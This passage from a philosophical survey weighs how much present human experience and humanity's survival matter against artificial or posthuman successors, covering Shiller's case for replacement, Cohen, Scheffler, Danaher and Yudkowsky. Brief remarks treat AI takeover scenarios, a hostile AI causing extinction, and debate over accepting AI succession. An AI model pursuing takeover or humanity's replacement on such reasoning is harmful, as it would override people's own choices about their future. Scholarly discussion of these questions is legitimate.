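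How much she should care depends on what matters in survival. Gustafsson and Kosonen distinguish psychological connectedness (direct links, such as remembering an earlier experience) from psychological continuity (overlapping chains of those links). A woman of 80 may remember nothing from when she was five, but she remembers being 40, and at 40 she remembered being five. She is continuous with the child without being directly connected to her.

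Suppose that an emulation keeps a proportion w of its psychology from one year to the next, and that connections weaken along the chain. Its wellbeing n years from now then counts for wⁿ as much as wellbeing that is fully the woman's own. If the emulation enjoys wellbeing u every year forever, the value to her now is

uw ÷ (1 − w).

If w is 0.99, an endless life is worth only as much to her as 99 years at full weight, and about 90% of that value comes from the first 230 years. The strong claim holds only if the emulation keeps at least 99.9999% of its psychology each year. Gustafsson and Kosonen doubt it would, because old memories take up space it could use for new knowledge.

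The distant future could still dominate if wellbeing grew quickly enough, which with w at 0.99 means slightly more than 1% a year. It could also dominate if the woman has as much reason to care about a later self at the end of a long chain as about herself tomorrow.

Gustafsson and Kosonen rely most on copying. They compare three outcomes for someone about to be uploaded:

- (A) One emulation runs for four years.
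- (A+) One emulation runs for four years and a second runs for one.
- (B) Two emulations run for three years each.

Suppose a person has one emulation in case A and two in case A+, and all the years the emulations live are equally good. One argument is that A+ is at least as good for the person as A, since the second emulation takes nothing away from the first. Case B is better than A+, because one emulation loses a year and the other gains two. B is therefore better than A, and what matters is the total number of good years across all the copies. If copies go on making copies, that total could grow faster than the connections between them fade.

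Someone who wants one continuing life may reject the argument's first step, because they may see no benefit in a second emulation and regard B as the loss of a year. Adding up years across copies also implies that, for any number of blissful copies, a large enough number of copies whose lives are barely worth living would be better for the original person. Gustafsson and Kosonen accept this consequence, but many others will not.

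### Keeping the people but losing the experience

If prudential longtermism is true, preserving people could be worth an enormous amount even on a person-affecting view. But little of that value need lie in present-day human experience, as is also true for people who greatly expand their minds. Consider a woman who lives for a hundred years much as people do now, then for a million years as an emulation that keeps changing. If every year is equally good and counts equally, her first century contributes about 0.01% of her life's value. If everyone alive today had a life like hers, then on the strict person-affecting view nearly all the value of the future would lie in the lives of existing people, but only about 0.01% of it would come from present-day human experience.

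If connections fade by 1% a year, by contrast, the first hundred years supply about 63% of everything that is good for her, and little of the value comes from a time when she has almost nothing in common with her present self. So the value of present-day human experience for people now alive depends heavily on whether they should care about such distant future selves.

Keeping one's memories doesn't require having human experiences, though, or vice versa. A person could forget her first thousand years and still enjoy ripe pears and quarrel with her friends, or remember every day of them while having experiences no human has ever had. She might also choose to keep living a human sort of life for a million years. The philosopher Larry Temkin worries that a very long life would become boring, and says he has listened to his favourite rock music so often that it no longer gives him much pleasure.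 Gustafsson and Kosonen suggest that he try new music. If new music eventually runs out too, a person who wants to keep enjoying life may have to change into something less human.

The same reasoning affects how much danger people now alive should accept in order to get life-extending technology soon. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers when to develop AI far more capable than humans, looking only at the interests of existing people. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without such AI and 1,400 with it. Launching it immediately would raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If it would extend their lives by only 20 years, the limit falls to about 33%. Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work. In a critical reply, *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the push to accelerate AI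 abhorrent in present circumstances.

People who want to delay AI usually appeal to the vast number of future lives that extinction would prevent. Critics reply that AI systems might replace humanity and live equally good lives, in which case the total view gives no reason to object to the replacement itself. They conclude that the usual case for delay depends on a preference for the human species. Appealing instead to the interests of people now alive would not clearly justify delay, since some of them would die waiting for treatments that AI might have produced.

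### How bad do people think extinction would be?

Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Peace is best and extinction is worst, but he asked whether the difference between the first two is bigger than the difference between the last two. The answer depends on how much weight someone gives to future people. If only existing people count, the first difference is 99 times as big as the second. On the hybrid view with a weight of 1,000 and 10²⁰ future lives, the second is about ten million times as big as the first, assuming humanity would eventually recover from the war that kills 99%. Parfit thought the second difference was bigger, and expected most people to disagree.

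In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested Parfit's prediction. They replaced the war with an unspecified catastrophe and reduced the death toll in the middle outcome to 80% of people, so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then judged whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

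The researchers randomly assigned people to different versions of the question. One was about zebras instead of humans. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third included a reminder to think about long-term consequences, and a fourth described a very long future without war, crime, depression or sadness. The table gives the percentage who thought the step to extinction was bigger.

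| Version | UK public | US public | Oxford students | People most concerned with existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very long and good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The samples contained 1,251, 855, 196 and 71 people respectively. The percentages leave out anyone who ranked the outcomes differently, including about a third of the Oxford students who got the basic question. Among the British and American public, all the differences from the basic question were statistically significant except the one for sterility in the United States.

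Parfit's prediction was right for the basic question, but responses to the other versions make it hard to interpret the results as support for a person-affecting view. Reminding participants that humanity could have a long future roughly doubled the proportion who thought the step to extinction was bigger. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and often fail to consider what would come later. Someone who firmly believed that possible people don't matter would have no reason to change their answer after reading how happy those people would be.

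We can't tell from the results how much weight people give to existing lives, because participants said which step was bigger but not by how much. If someone holds the hybrid view, expects 10²⁰ future lives if humanity survives, and still thinks the first step is bigger in the version with 80% deaths, they must give an existing life at least 17 billion times as much weight as a future life. But the basic question didn't mention the size of the future, and participants may have imagined a few more centuries at most.

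We also can't tell exactly what made the good future persuasive. Participants who read about it also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, and some may have cared more about that than about the happy lives. None of the versions described a flourishing successor civilisation without humans, so the answers don't show how much of the loss people would attribute to the end of human experience in particular.

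The surveys in *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) give more direct evidence about neutrality. Participants thought it was good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones, so they didn't regard creating people as morally neutral. They also thought it better to add suffering people to an even more miserable world if this raised average wellbeing, and their preference for greater total wellbeing became stronger after they were prompted to reflect. Because these judgements were so unstable, the results are better evidence of what people are inclined to say than of which view is correct.

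People may still prefer longer lives to more lives. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* describes an unpublished survey in which 198 British people chose between possible future worlds. Sixty-nine per cent preferred 2 million people living for 100 years to 64 million living for 75, although the larger population would have 24 times as many years of life. The preference weakened once lives passed 150 years. The survey was about future people, so it isn't evidence of special concern for anyone alive today. But it suggests that many people would not simply add up years of life as someone who holds the total view would.

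The most recent large set of studies asked about extinction but did not repeat Parfit's comparison. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in the United States and China. In each of three samples, between 66% and 70% said that extinction within the next century would be bad, and fewer than 10% said it would be good. Yet Americans ranked reducing the risk sixth out of eight social priorities, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. That ranking could reflect a preference for helping people who already exist, but Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine such preferences rigorously. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly for thinking extinction bad included the pain of those who would die, a duty to protect future generations, and the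 loss of all human progress. People have built that progress together over many generations, and adding up the wellbeing of existing or possible individuals may not capture it.

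## Is there reason to keep humanity if something better could replace it?

Losing human progress might seem easier to accept if something better took humanity's place. *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (Shiller, 2017) argues that once we can create artificial beings whose lives are much better than ours, we should arrange for humanity to die out and leave its resources to them.

### The case for replacement

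Shiller makes two assumptions about technology. The first is that we will be able to build minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, so that they can fall in love, write novels and enjoy mathematics. The second is that it will be fairly easy to leave human failings out of them. Natural selection favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made anyone happy. It left us with bodies that wear out, desires we can't satisfy and a readiness to be cruel to one another.

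His moral premise is the Future Beneficence Principle, which says that we should make future generations much better off whenever the sacrifice for us is fairly small, even if this changes who those future people are. He defends it by starting from a belief most people already hold, that we shouldn't make ourselves better off when future generations would lose far more than we gain. For example, it would be wrong to go on heating the planet for profit, despite the non-identity problem.

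Someone who accepts the ban on harming future people but denies that we must benefit them needs a difference between lowering their wellbeing and failing to raise it. With an existing person the difference is clear, because we can ask how she would otherwise have fared. But if each choice leads to a different set of people, no one's wellbeing goes up or down. A rule against lowering future wellbeing can then only forbid choosing a worse-off population over a better-off one, so it also favours the better-off one. Shiller adds that nearly every policy with long-term effects does future people some harm and some good, so if only the harm counted, we would have to reject policies that are good on the whole.

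Shiller argues for replacing humanity because human lives fall well short of the best possible lives and use land and energy that could support better ones. Under his proposal, people now alive would live out their lives and raise artificial children, or each generation would be much smaller than the last. Neither option involves force or suicide. He leaves open whether we have a duty to do this, and accepts that people may have a right to have human children anyway.

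This argument can be made without the total view. It needs only the claim that the future is better if a future generation is better off, whoever its members are. Many people who are neutral about the number of future lives accept that claim.

One objection to replacing humanity is that struggle and imperfection give human life its depth. Shiller replies that designers could include whatever imperfections make a life better, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the human mixture were the best one. Parents don't teach their children to be bad with money so that solvency will mean more to them later. Another objection is that we could improve human beings instead. Shiller answers that starting afresh is probably easier than repairing bodies that weren't designed for it, and that improved humans would still need food and space.

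The third objection is that humans add to the variety of the world. Shiller thinks artificial beings could be more varied than we are. If some variety does depend on humans, a token number of them could live on in small communities. He doubts that anything valuable in preserving a species would require more than that. If he is right, preservation would need almost no resources, but we still wouldn't know how much value the small communities would contribute.

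Shiller also says that a critic could deny that artificial minds are possible, deny that we owe much to future generations, or identify something valuable in humanity that nothing else can replace. He can't see what that would be, and thinks it ad hoc to pick out our natural origins. The philosopher G. A. Cohen offers an answer that applies even if the artificial beings' experiences are as good as ours.

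### Keeping what already exists

Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias in favour of keeping valuable things, even when something more valuable could replace them. Cohen was a Marxist, and by conservatism he didn't mean a party's politics. Suppose a museum owns a fine old painting, and a machine could dissolve it and use the pigments to make a slightly finer one. If all that matters is how much beauty there is, the museum should run the machine. Cohen argues that we should value the painting itself, not merely as a container for beauty.

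Cohen distinguishes two ways of valuing something that don't depend on how much value it has or what type. We can value it as the particular thing it is, as any visitor to the museum could value the painting. Or we can value it because of its special relation to us. A chipped bowl that belonged to someone's grandmother may have this personal value for her family but not for anyone else.

A perfect replica satisfies neither attitude. Suppose someone destroys the bowl during the night and leaves an exact copy in its place. A person who valued that particular bowl has lost it, and the copy lacks the original's personal value because the grandmother never ate from it. The family would have lost something even if they never found out, and even if the copy were more beautiful than the original. For the same reason, Cohen's bias counts against replacing people with exact replicas as well as with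 better beings. Whether an emulation is the original person or only a replica is a further question.

*Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) argues that many cases like Cohen's can be explained more simply, without a special bias, because historical significance is itself a source of final value. On this view, the original is worth more than the replica, as Lincoln's pen may be, so someone who keeps it is choosing the more valuable thing. The paper grants that we may still seem to have stronger reason to preserve historically significant things than to create more value of that sort.

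In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) distinguishes three explanations of the bias and prefers one he calls object-affecting conservatism. It resembles a person-affecting view but concerns valuable objects instead of people. On this view, destroying the painting is bad for the painting, but a finer painting that no one makes loses nothing. If this is right, Cohen's bias may have the same source as the priority many people give to existing people.

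Cohen does not say how strong the bias should be. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes a draft in which Cohen tells readers not to expect an answer. Suppose the bias justifies refusing any replacement up to ten times as valuable as what already exists. On Bostrom's estimate for biological humans, everyone alive today would account for about one part in 10¹³ of the value of a settled supercluster. Giving them ten times the weight raises that to about one part in 10¹². For them to make up a tenth of the total, the bias would have to justify refusing a replacement a trillion times as valuable, and it is hard to believe that a bias toward existing paintings or people should be that strong.

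According to Mogensen, Cohen thinks the bias should also apply to valuable things that come into existence later, just as it applies to those that exist now. Once a digital civilisation was flourishing, the bias would therefore count against dismantling it to make room for humans.

The bias also doesn't clearly count against Shiller's proposal, since no existing person would die early under it. The humans who would otherwise have been born in 2300 don't exist yet, so there is nothing to conserve. A conservative might want existing people to live much longer, but that would be an objection to letting people die, and it would apply equally if those people had human children. An objection to gradual replacement has to appeal to something that outlasts individuals, such as a culture or humanity itself.

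### A constraint or part of the outcome?

Even if there is strong reason not to replace humanity, it might not follow that a future without humanity is worse. Breaking a promise can be wrong even when it leads to a slightly better outcome, and replacing humanity might be wrong in the same way. The need to preserve humanity would then limit what we may do to reach a good future, even though preserving it would add nothing to that future's value.

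Cohen thought his view was incompatible with always bringing about the best outcome. Mogensen replies that this doesn't follow, because we could rank outcomes partly by how long valuable things last. On such a ranking, the end of humanity makes the future worse even if nobody is to blame for it. Suppose a natural disease gradually makes everyone infertile, and artificial beings who already exist go on to flourish for a billion years. An objection to causing our own extinction doesn't apply here, so anyone who thinks this future is worse for the absence of humans believes that humanity contributes to the value of the outcome.

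Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes two kinds of views about why human extinction would be bad. On equivalence views, it is bad only because of how it comes about, for instance through violent deaths. On further-loss views, the fact that humanity no longer exists is an additional loss. On an equivalence view, a painless and voluntary replacement would not be bad, but extinction caused by a hostile AI system would be terrible.

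The philosopher Toby Handfield thinks the most important reasons to prolong our species are partial ones, which will come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He expects impartial reasons to favour ending the species eventually, so our descendants may have to choose between what they owe one another and what would be best overall. If he is right, people could have excellent reasons to keep humanity going even if its survival made the future no better from an impartial point of view.

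### Humanity as valuable in itself

In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) argues that humanity has final value, and that trying to sustain it is the right response to that value. Recognising that something has such value involves caring about whether it continues to exist. On Mogensen's account, Frick finds humanity's final value in our unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities. Frick rejects the idea that we should ensure humanity's survival to maximise the number of happy lives.

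Many people want humanity to last for a very long time but don't want each century to have as many people as possible. If humanity's survival mattered only because of the happy lives it makes possible, doubling the population for a thousand years would be as good as surviving for a second thousand years at the original size.

Appealing to our capacities isn't enough to answer Shiller, though, because he assumes that artificial beings could have all of them, perhaps to a higher degree. To rule out replacement, Frick's argument also needs Cohen's idea that the old painting's qualities give us reason to keep that particular painting, rather than replace it with another that has the same qualities.

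The share of the future's value that this could account for depends on how we count new lives. Suppose humanity's survival is worth three times the combined wellbeing of the 10¹⁰ people alive today. This figure is arbitrary, but it doesn't grow with the population. If there will be 10²⁰ future people, each with as much wellbeing as a person alive today, the shares are as follows.

| Weight on a new life, compared with an existing one | Share of value from humanity's survival |
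|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00000003% |
| One millionth | 0.03% |
| One billionth | 21% |
| 0 | 75% |

On the total view, humanity's final value is a negligible part of the value of the future unless it is astronomically large, but for someone who gives no weight to new lives, a fairly modest final value could make up most of it. Preserving that value would not take many resources either, because a species that survives on one planet survives just as surely as one that fills a galaxy. Shiller's token communities might be too small if humanity's value depends partly on its science, art and political life, which need a sizeable society, but one planet could hold such a society.

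### The trouble with neutrality

The last row of the table relies on combining Frick's view with neutrality about new lives, which is difficult because of a problem the philosopher John Broome calls greediness. Suppose adding a woman with a wellbeing of 5 would leave the world exactly as good as before, and so would adding her with a wellbeing of 6. The two resulting worlds would then be equally good. But the second is better, because she is happier in it. Neutrality must therefore mean something looser, such as that a world with her is neither better nor worse than a world without her, and not exactly as good either.

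Once we allow this looseness, it affects other goods too. Raising the woman's wellbeing from 5 to 6 is an improvement, yet it doesn't make the world better than one in which she never exists. Similarly, humanity's survival could be good in itself, yet a future with both humanity and billions of new people might be no better than one with neither. Mogensen concludes that people who accept neutrality face obstacles in showing that human survival is desirable overall. The 75% figure avoids this problem only because it is based on giving new lives a value of exactly zero.

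Mogensen also questions whether humanity deserves to be conserved. Cohen's bias applies only to things that are valuable on the whole, so an unjust institution with some good features doesn't qualify. Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust the end of humankind would no longer be a special tragedy, because the species had lost its worthy status. Mogensen thinks that if a future with humanity would contain so much suffering that the total view favours extinction, this is strong evidence that humanity isn't valuable on the whole. Conservatism would then give little reason to keep humanity when the total view favours extinction, which is when such a reason is most needed.

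Our treatment of other species also complicates the conservative case for keeping humanity. Extinction rates among mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians over the last 500 years are at least as high as those that produced the five great mass extinctions. Someone who wants to conserve species and ecosystems therefore has reason to see humanity as their greatest threat. New forms of life do appear after a mass extinction, and today's tropical rainforests arose as a result of the extinction that followed an asteroid impact 66 million years ago. Mogensen thinks this offers little comfort to conservatives, who want to keep the particular things that exist now. If we expect conservatives to mourn humanity even when its successors are excellent, we should expect them to mourn a rainforest in the same way.

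### The human line or the human kind of experience?

It is also unclear what counts as humanity surviving. Frick raises this question at the end of his paper but gives no positive answer. *‘Humanity’*, a paper on what the word refers to, suggests that few people think of humanity as simply all the humans alive, and that people instead treat it more like a corporate body that exists independently of its members.

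Two histories could end with the same digital civilisation, whose feelings have no name in any human language. In the first, parents change their children a little in every generation, and after a million years their descendants have become that civilisation's digital minds. In the second, engineers build the minds next century and humanity dies out. The first history may have lost nothing if what matters is that the human line continues, but both have lost everything that matters if that is today's kind of experience.

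Frick's emphasis on capacities supports preserving the human lineage more than preserving present-day human experience. Our descendants could keep and even extend our ability to reason and to care for one another while their experience became very unlike ours. An argument for keeping present-day human experience would have to rest on the claim that our way of living and feeling deserves to be conserved as it is. Someone who believes this must also regret many changes that people might freely choose, such as an end to grief or ageing.

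Perfectionism, another view in Mogensen's survey, might seem to favour human lives. Perfectionists think that excellence in fields such as art, science and sport is good in itself, whether or not it makes anyone happier. In Thomas Hurka's version, excellence is the full development of the capacities central to human nature. Hurka also thinks that excellence should be averaged rather than added up. Mogensen's example is the film director Francis Ford Coppola, whose career might have been a greater achievement if he had retired in 1980, after *Apocalypse Now*, and taken up winemaking.

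If that is right, filling more galaxies with people adds nothing to human excellence unless they match the standards of the past. A small, brilliant population could do as well as an enormous one, and a mediocre future might be worse than none. Standards might also be hard to maintain, because humanity might eventually run out of new things to achieve. Hurka suggests that the first proof of a theorem or the first ascent of a mountain is worth the most, and that repetitions are worth less and less.

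This kind of perfectionism also does not easily explain why human nature should stay as it is. In H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, some humans have evolved by the year 802,701 into small, weak creatures with little intelligence. They fully develop the few capacities they have, so Hurka's theory seems to imply that nothing about their condition is regrettable, which Mogensen finds hard to believe.

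### Depending on the people who come after us

Samuel Scheffler's reason for wanting humanity to continue concerns people alive now. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), "afterlife" means the lives of other people after one's own death. He asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age, but that a catastrophe will destroy all human life 30 days after they die. In a second case, nobody dies early, but everyone is infertile, so the people now alive are the last. Scheffler predicts that in both cases we would despair and lose interest in much of what we now care about. A researcher might see less point in looking for a cure for cancer if there would soon be no one left to cure.

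Scheffler thinks these reactions show that we care about more than our own experiences, since we would be dead before the catastrophe. He also thinks they show that our values are partly conservative. We want what we value to last, and other people can preserve it when we no longer can.

The survival of humanity could then be very good for people alive today. On a strict person-affecting view, nearly all of the future's value lies in existing people's lives, so if the prospect of later generations supplied half of what makes those lives good, it would account for about half of the total. On the total view, the same benefit would be a tiny share of the future's value, because it goes to only ten billion people. Either way, this benefit lies in the lives of people alive now, and later generations are a condition for it.

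In his Boston Review article *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler also makes the stronger claim that, in one specific sense, our own survival matters less to us than humanity's. He argues that we go on with our lives knowing that everyone now alive will die, but would not if we learned that there would be no more generations.

Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, argues that this comparison is a mistake because in the infertility case, the people now alive will die and no one will replace them, so the case can't show which of the two losses is worse.

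| | New generations continue | No new generations |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive live on indefinitely | 11,000 | ? |
| People now alive die as usual | 10,000 | 100 |

If both groups were going to continue, losing the first would reduce the value by 1,000, and then losing the second, new generations, would reduce it by another 9,900. The second loss is almost ten times as large only because we removed new generations last, so it doesn't show that they matter more. Similarly, a traveller crossing a desert with apples and oranges can survive on either fruit alone but will die if both go bad. The fruit that goes bad second isn't more important for that reason.

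Hiller suspects that many people, if forced to choose, would prefer an indefinitely long life for those now alive to an endless series of new generations, but he treats this as a question for surveys. He also points out that we don't regard future people as irreplaceable. No one thinks it a tragedy if some decision means that a different but equally happy set of people will live in 2300, but we would be appalled if people already alive were replaced in the same way. This suggests that we see today's people as irreplaceable more than we see the human line that way.

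The despair might have nothing to do with conservatism either. *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality* (Cholbi 2015) agrees that we have reason to hope humanity outlives us, but argues that people with very different values could share this hope. Someone who cares only about experiences can feel sympathy for the last generation, who would watch their families die and their projects fail. Someone who wants as much good as possible can want more generations because they allow more good to occur. Cholbi also doubts that valuing something always means wanting to preserve it, since childhood is a valuable stage of life but it would be misguided to want to remain a child forever.

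### Could artificial offspring carry on from us?

If we need successors, they may not have to be human. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher accepts Scheffler's claim that later generations help give our lives meaning, and adds that we have reason to pursue whatever is most likely to secure them. He argues that artificial offspring would do this better than biological children alone. He starts from Scheffler's infertility case, in which no more children are born and we despair at the loss of generations of strangers. We must therefore care about more than our own genetic descendants. Danaher thinks our successors don't have to belong to our species either, but they do have to live roughly as we do, have similar concerns and be willing to build on our knowledge and art.

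Artificial beings could do that without many of our weaknesses. They wouldn't need oxygen or water and could survive journeys between the stars, so they could continue human projects long after the Earth became uninhabitable. Danaher doesn't want to end human reproduction, and thinks that human and artificial children could carry on from us together, so he asks for much less than Shiller does. But he is stricter about what the successors are like. Their abilities must be within the human range or slightly beyond it, because beings drastically different from us might stop caring about what we began. A civilisation of alien minds could be as happy as Shiller hopes without giving us any sense that it was carrying on from us.

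Danaher tests his view with a version of the doomsday case in which the next generation will consist entirely of artificial beings who share many of our hopes, and a catastrophe will destroy them 30 days after we die. He expects us to feel much the same despair. Perhaps we would, but Hiller's point about the fruit applies here too. Losing artificial successors could be dreadful when there are no other successors, even if human ones would have been better. Finding out whether artificial successors would be as good as human ones requires comparing the two futures directly.

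Humans and the artificial beings that replaced them might differ in how vulnerable they are. Scheffler thinks that many of our values make sense only for creatures who face illness, danger and death. Danaher replies that artificial beings could still have accidents, suffer violence or run out of power. He also suggests that they might do without hunger and physical pain, relying on some other warning of danger. Such beings could study the stars and write music as we do, but they would not know what it is like to eat after a long day without food or to wake up after a fever has gone.

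## Would a future without human-like experience lose most of its value?

Present-day human experience here means experience of the same kind as ours, whatever species has it and whenever they live. If an experience has to resemble ours to be good, very different minds would add little value to the future, however happy they seemed. This would include our own descendants if their experience became unrecognisable, but not aliens whose lives felt like ours, who would count in full. Some particular human experiences, such as hunger and fever, could perhaps disappear without any loss of value.

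### A mind that never gets bored

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues that value is fragile, meaning that a future will contain almost nothing worthwhile unless the goals that shape it descend in detail from human morality. In one of his examples, a mind has nearly all our values but doesn't object to repetition, so it works out which experience is best and replays it until the end of time. Another mind cares about feelings but not about what they refer to, so it constantly feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. A third makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so no one enjoys them.

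Yudkowsky thinks each of these futures has lost nearly all its value, even though each has most of the ingredients of a good one. This can happen if value is a product of several factors, because the product is zero when any factor is zero. A powerful mind could reduce a factor to zero because it will give up anything it doesn't value for the slightest gain in something it does. If repeating the best experience yields 1% more happiness than a varied life, a mind that cares only about happiness will choose repetition. Someone who thinks value is happiness multiplied by variety will value the result at 1.01 × 0 = 0.

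Yudkowsky argues that a successful mind need not dislike repetition. Boredom drives animals to explore, but exploring is useful only until one has found the best option. One critic replies that animals that have to learn a great deal, such as parrots, dogs and people, suffer from boredom, while spiders and sea urchins apparently don't. The critic concludes that minds will keep something like boredom for as long as they have to compete in a changing world. A civilisation with no rivals left might lose it.

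Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, doubts that small errors would do so much damage. In examples like Yudkowsky's, someone lists human values and leaves one off, but a system that learns from examples makes different mistakes. A person describing a face in words might forget the nostrils, whereas a system trained on pictures of faces will usually produce something very like a face. Grace also questions the assumption that an AI would take over suddenly and keep its first set of values forever. Corporations already pursue aims that differ from most people's, and law and social pressure partly correct them. If AI gained influence gradually, people might be able to correct it too. Even if some errors remained, the world could still be wonderful, though not the best possible.

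Most of Grace's argument concerns how likely we are to end up with a mind that repeats itself forever. Someone could agree with her about that and still think such a future would be worthless. Her last point is more relevant to how much value a near miss would lose. Even if value is the product of seven factors, a future that scored 0.97 on each would be worth about 0.81.

Yudkowsky defends human values, which don't necessarily require human-like experience. He says he would welcome a galactic civilisation of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't share, and thinks the future will look like that if things go right. He also thinks we might want to befriend an alien species that had evolved just sympathy, boredom and consciousness. The table separates the values that govern a future from the kind of experience it contains.

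| | Human values govern the future | Other values govern it |
|---|---|---|
| Experience like ours | A flourishing human society | One human wedding day, replayed forever |
| Experience unlike ours | Strange beings who explore, learn and care for one another | One alien pleasure, replayed forever |

If Yudkowsky's argument is right, both futures on the left could be excellent and both on the right are nearly worthless. Replaying a human wedding day would be no better than replaying an alien pleasure. Anyone who thinks the strange beings' future has also lost most of its value needs a separate argument that human-like experience matters in itself.

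### Counting experiences by how much they resemble ours

*Morally valuable post-human futures?*, a forum post by a writer posting as Lila, offers such an argument. If happiness is just having one's goals satisfied, a machine that wants only paper clips would be happy in a universe full of them, but few people think that universe would be wonderful. Lila also imagines an electrical switch with one position labelled "pleasure" and the other "pain", and asks whether we would care which way it was set. Lila proposes taking human experience as the standard and valuing the experiences of animals and other beings to the extent that they resemble it, which would make many posthuman futures neither good nor bad.

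The switch example shows that satisfying a goal isn't enough for wellbeing, but the switch also lacks consciousness, which could explain why we don't care about it. Resemblance to human minds may matter mainly as evidence that a mind is happy. One reader of the post gives the example of rats that receive electrical brain stimulation. We can infer that they enjoy it because their brain activity resembles a happy human's and they act as if they want more. The less a mind has in common with ours, the less confident we can be that it is happy. But doubting whether an experience is good is different from thinking that a good experience counts for little because it is unfamiliar.

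The resemblance view gives less weight to the wellbeing of minds unlike ours. Let e be the wellbeing these minds get from a unit of resources, as a multiple of what human-like minds get, and let r be the weight their wellbeing receives because of its limited resemblance to ours. If value adds up, a universe filled with these minds is worth r × e times as much as one filled with human-like lives. If e is 1,000 and r is 0.5, it is worth 500 times as much. With the same e, a future without human-like lives would lose more than half the achievable value only if r were below 0.0005, so unfamiliar experience would have to count for almost nothing.

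A more speculative part of the post defines consciousness as similarity to one's own mind. Lila acknowledges that, under this definition, an American would have to regard someone in sub-Saharan Africa as less conscious than a fellow American. Lila is very reluctant to accept this, and takes some comfort in how similar most human beings are.

The reader who discusses the rats objects that the resemblance view leads to mistakes. The reader imagines aliens who enjoy friendship and sex as we do but have never known music, humour or the pleasure of food. Being stabbed hurts them, but burning and drowning don't. If they valued only experiences like their own, they would see no point in our music and no reason to save us from a fire. Lila replies that the aliens would simply have different values, and that no one could show they were objectively wrong. The reader then asks whether Lila would say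 the same of aliens who saw nothing bad in human torture.

Lila can consistently answer yes, but doing so weakens the resemblance view. If the aliens aren't mistaken, neither are people who value posthuman experience, and the view only describes what some people care about. Lila also allows that some states might be better than ours if the difference is one of degree, as with a purer form of heroin. So even on this view, minds that felt familiar pleasures far more intensely than we do could be more valuable than we are.

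### Taking humanity's side

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether we may favour our own kind, usually with animals in mind. As *Science and Speciesism* recounts, Peter Singer popularised the term "speciesism" for a bias towards the interests of one's own species. Critics of speciesism hold that comparable interests deserve equal consideration regardless of species.

Bernard Williams defended special concern for human beings in his essay "The Human Prejudice". In one of his examples, included in the teaching outline *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")*, learning that a human being is trapped in a burning building moves us to help before we know anything about the person's intelligence or character. Williams also imagined an alien invasion, and thought the one question remaining would be "Which side are you on?", as quoted in *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), an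 article by Speaking of Research, a group that supports animal research.

*A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016) defends Williams against Singer and Julian Savulescu. Savulescu objects that Williams underestimates how similar speciesism is to racism and sexism, and ignores how arbitrary it is to care about species membership. One possible reply is that racists usually rely on false beliefs about other people, whereas someone who runs into a burning building to save a stranger needs no false beliefs about animals. That makes loyalty to humans more respectable, but it doesn't show that human experiences are better than others.

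The aliens could ask one another which side they were on, and each could have good reason to answer "ours". Neither side's loyalty would be evidence of which victory would lead to the better future. Loyalty to humanity also differs from attachment to human-like experience. If the invaders felt exactly as we do, while human settlers on another planet had changed beyond recognition, Williams's question would still give us reason to side with the settlers.

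*In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (Patrone, 2013) applies Williams's argument to the debate about genetic enhancement, whose supporters tend to deny that there is anything special about belonging to the human species. But enhanced people could have the same claim on our loyalty as the settlers, however much their experience had changed.

### Whether to accept AI successors

In 2025 people interested in AI safety debated a similar question, whether humanity should accept being succeeded by AI. One opponent of succession grants that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that requires biological humans. She objects because she prefers her own kind. She would not sterilise or kill her family so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them, and she thinks the same preference can extend to humanity.

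A critic answers that biology also gives us a desire to hurt people who oppose us, and that we work hard to suppress it. We can have an inclination without endorsing it on reflection. Defenders of a preference for one's own kind reply that the desire to hurt people undermines our other aims, but that this preference need not. The critic thinks the preference sometimes does too, because a world reserved for humans would leave no room for other forms of happiness.

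The same opponent accepts very gradual change, as long as each generation comes from the one before and endorses the next. She might even accept faster change inside a computer, if the computer accurately simulated her family and all their descendants as real lives. So she wants the human line to continue, but not necessarily with human-like experience.

Another participant suggests dividing up the universe, much as Shulman and Bostrom do. People with ordinary human values would get everything within a billion light years, and those with more cosmic ambitions would get the rest. But some people care about what happens everywhere. Someone who thinks it cruel to create children with an ordinary human capacity for suffering would still object if it happened in another galaxy.

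Others want to keep humans in charge as a precaution. We could be wrong about what makes a mind valuable, and if intelligence doesn't require consciousness, we might hand the universe to machines that feel nothing. This is a good reason to wait until we know more. In the meantime, it gives human-like experience instrumental value, because we can be confident that such experience is worth having.

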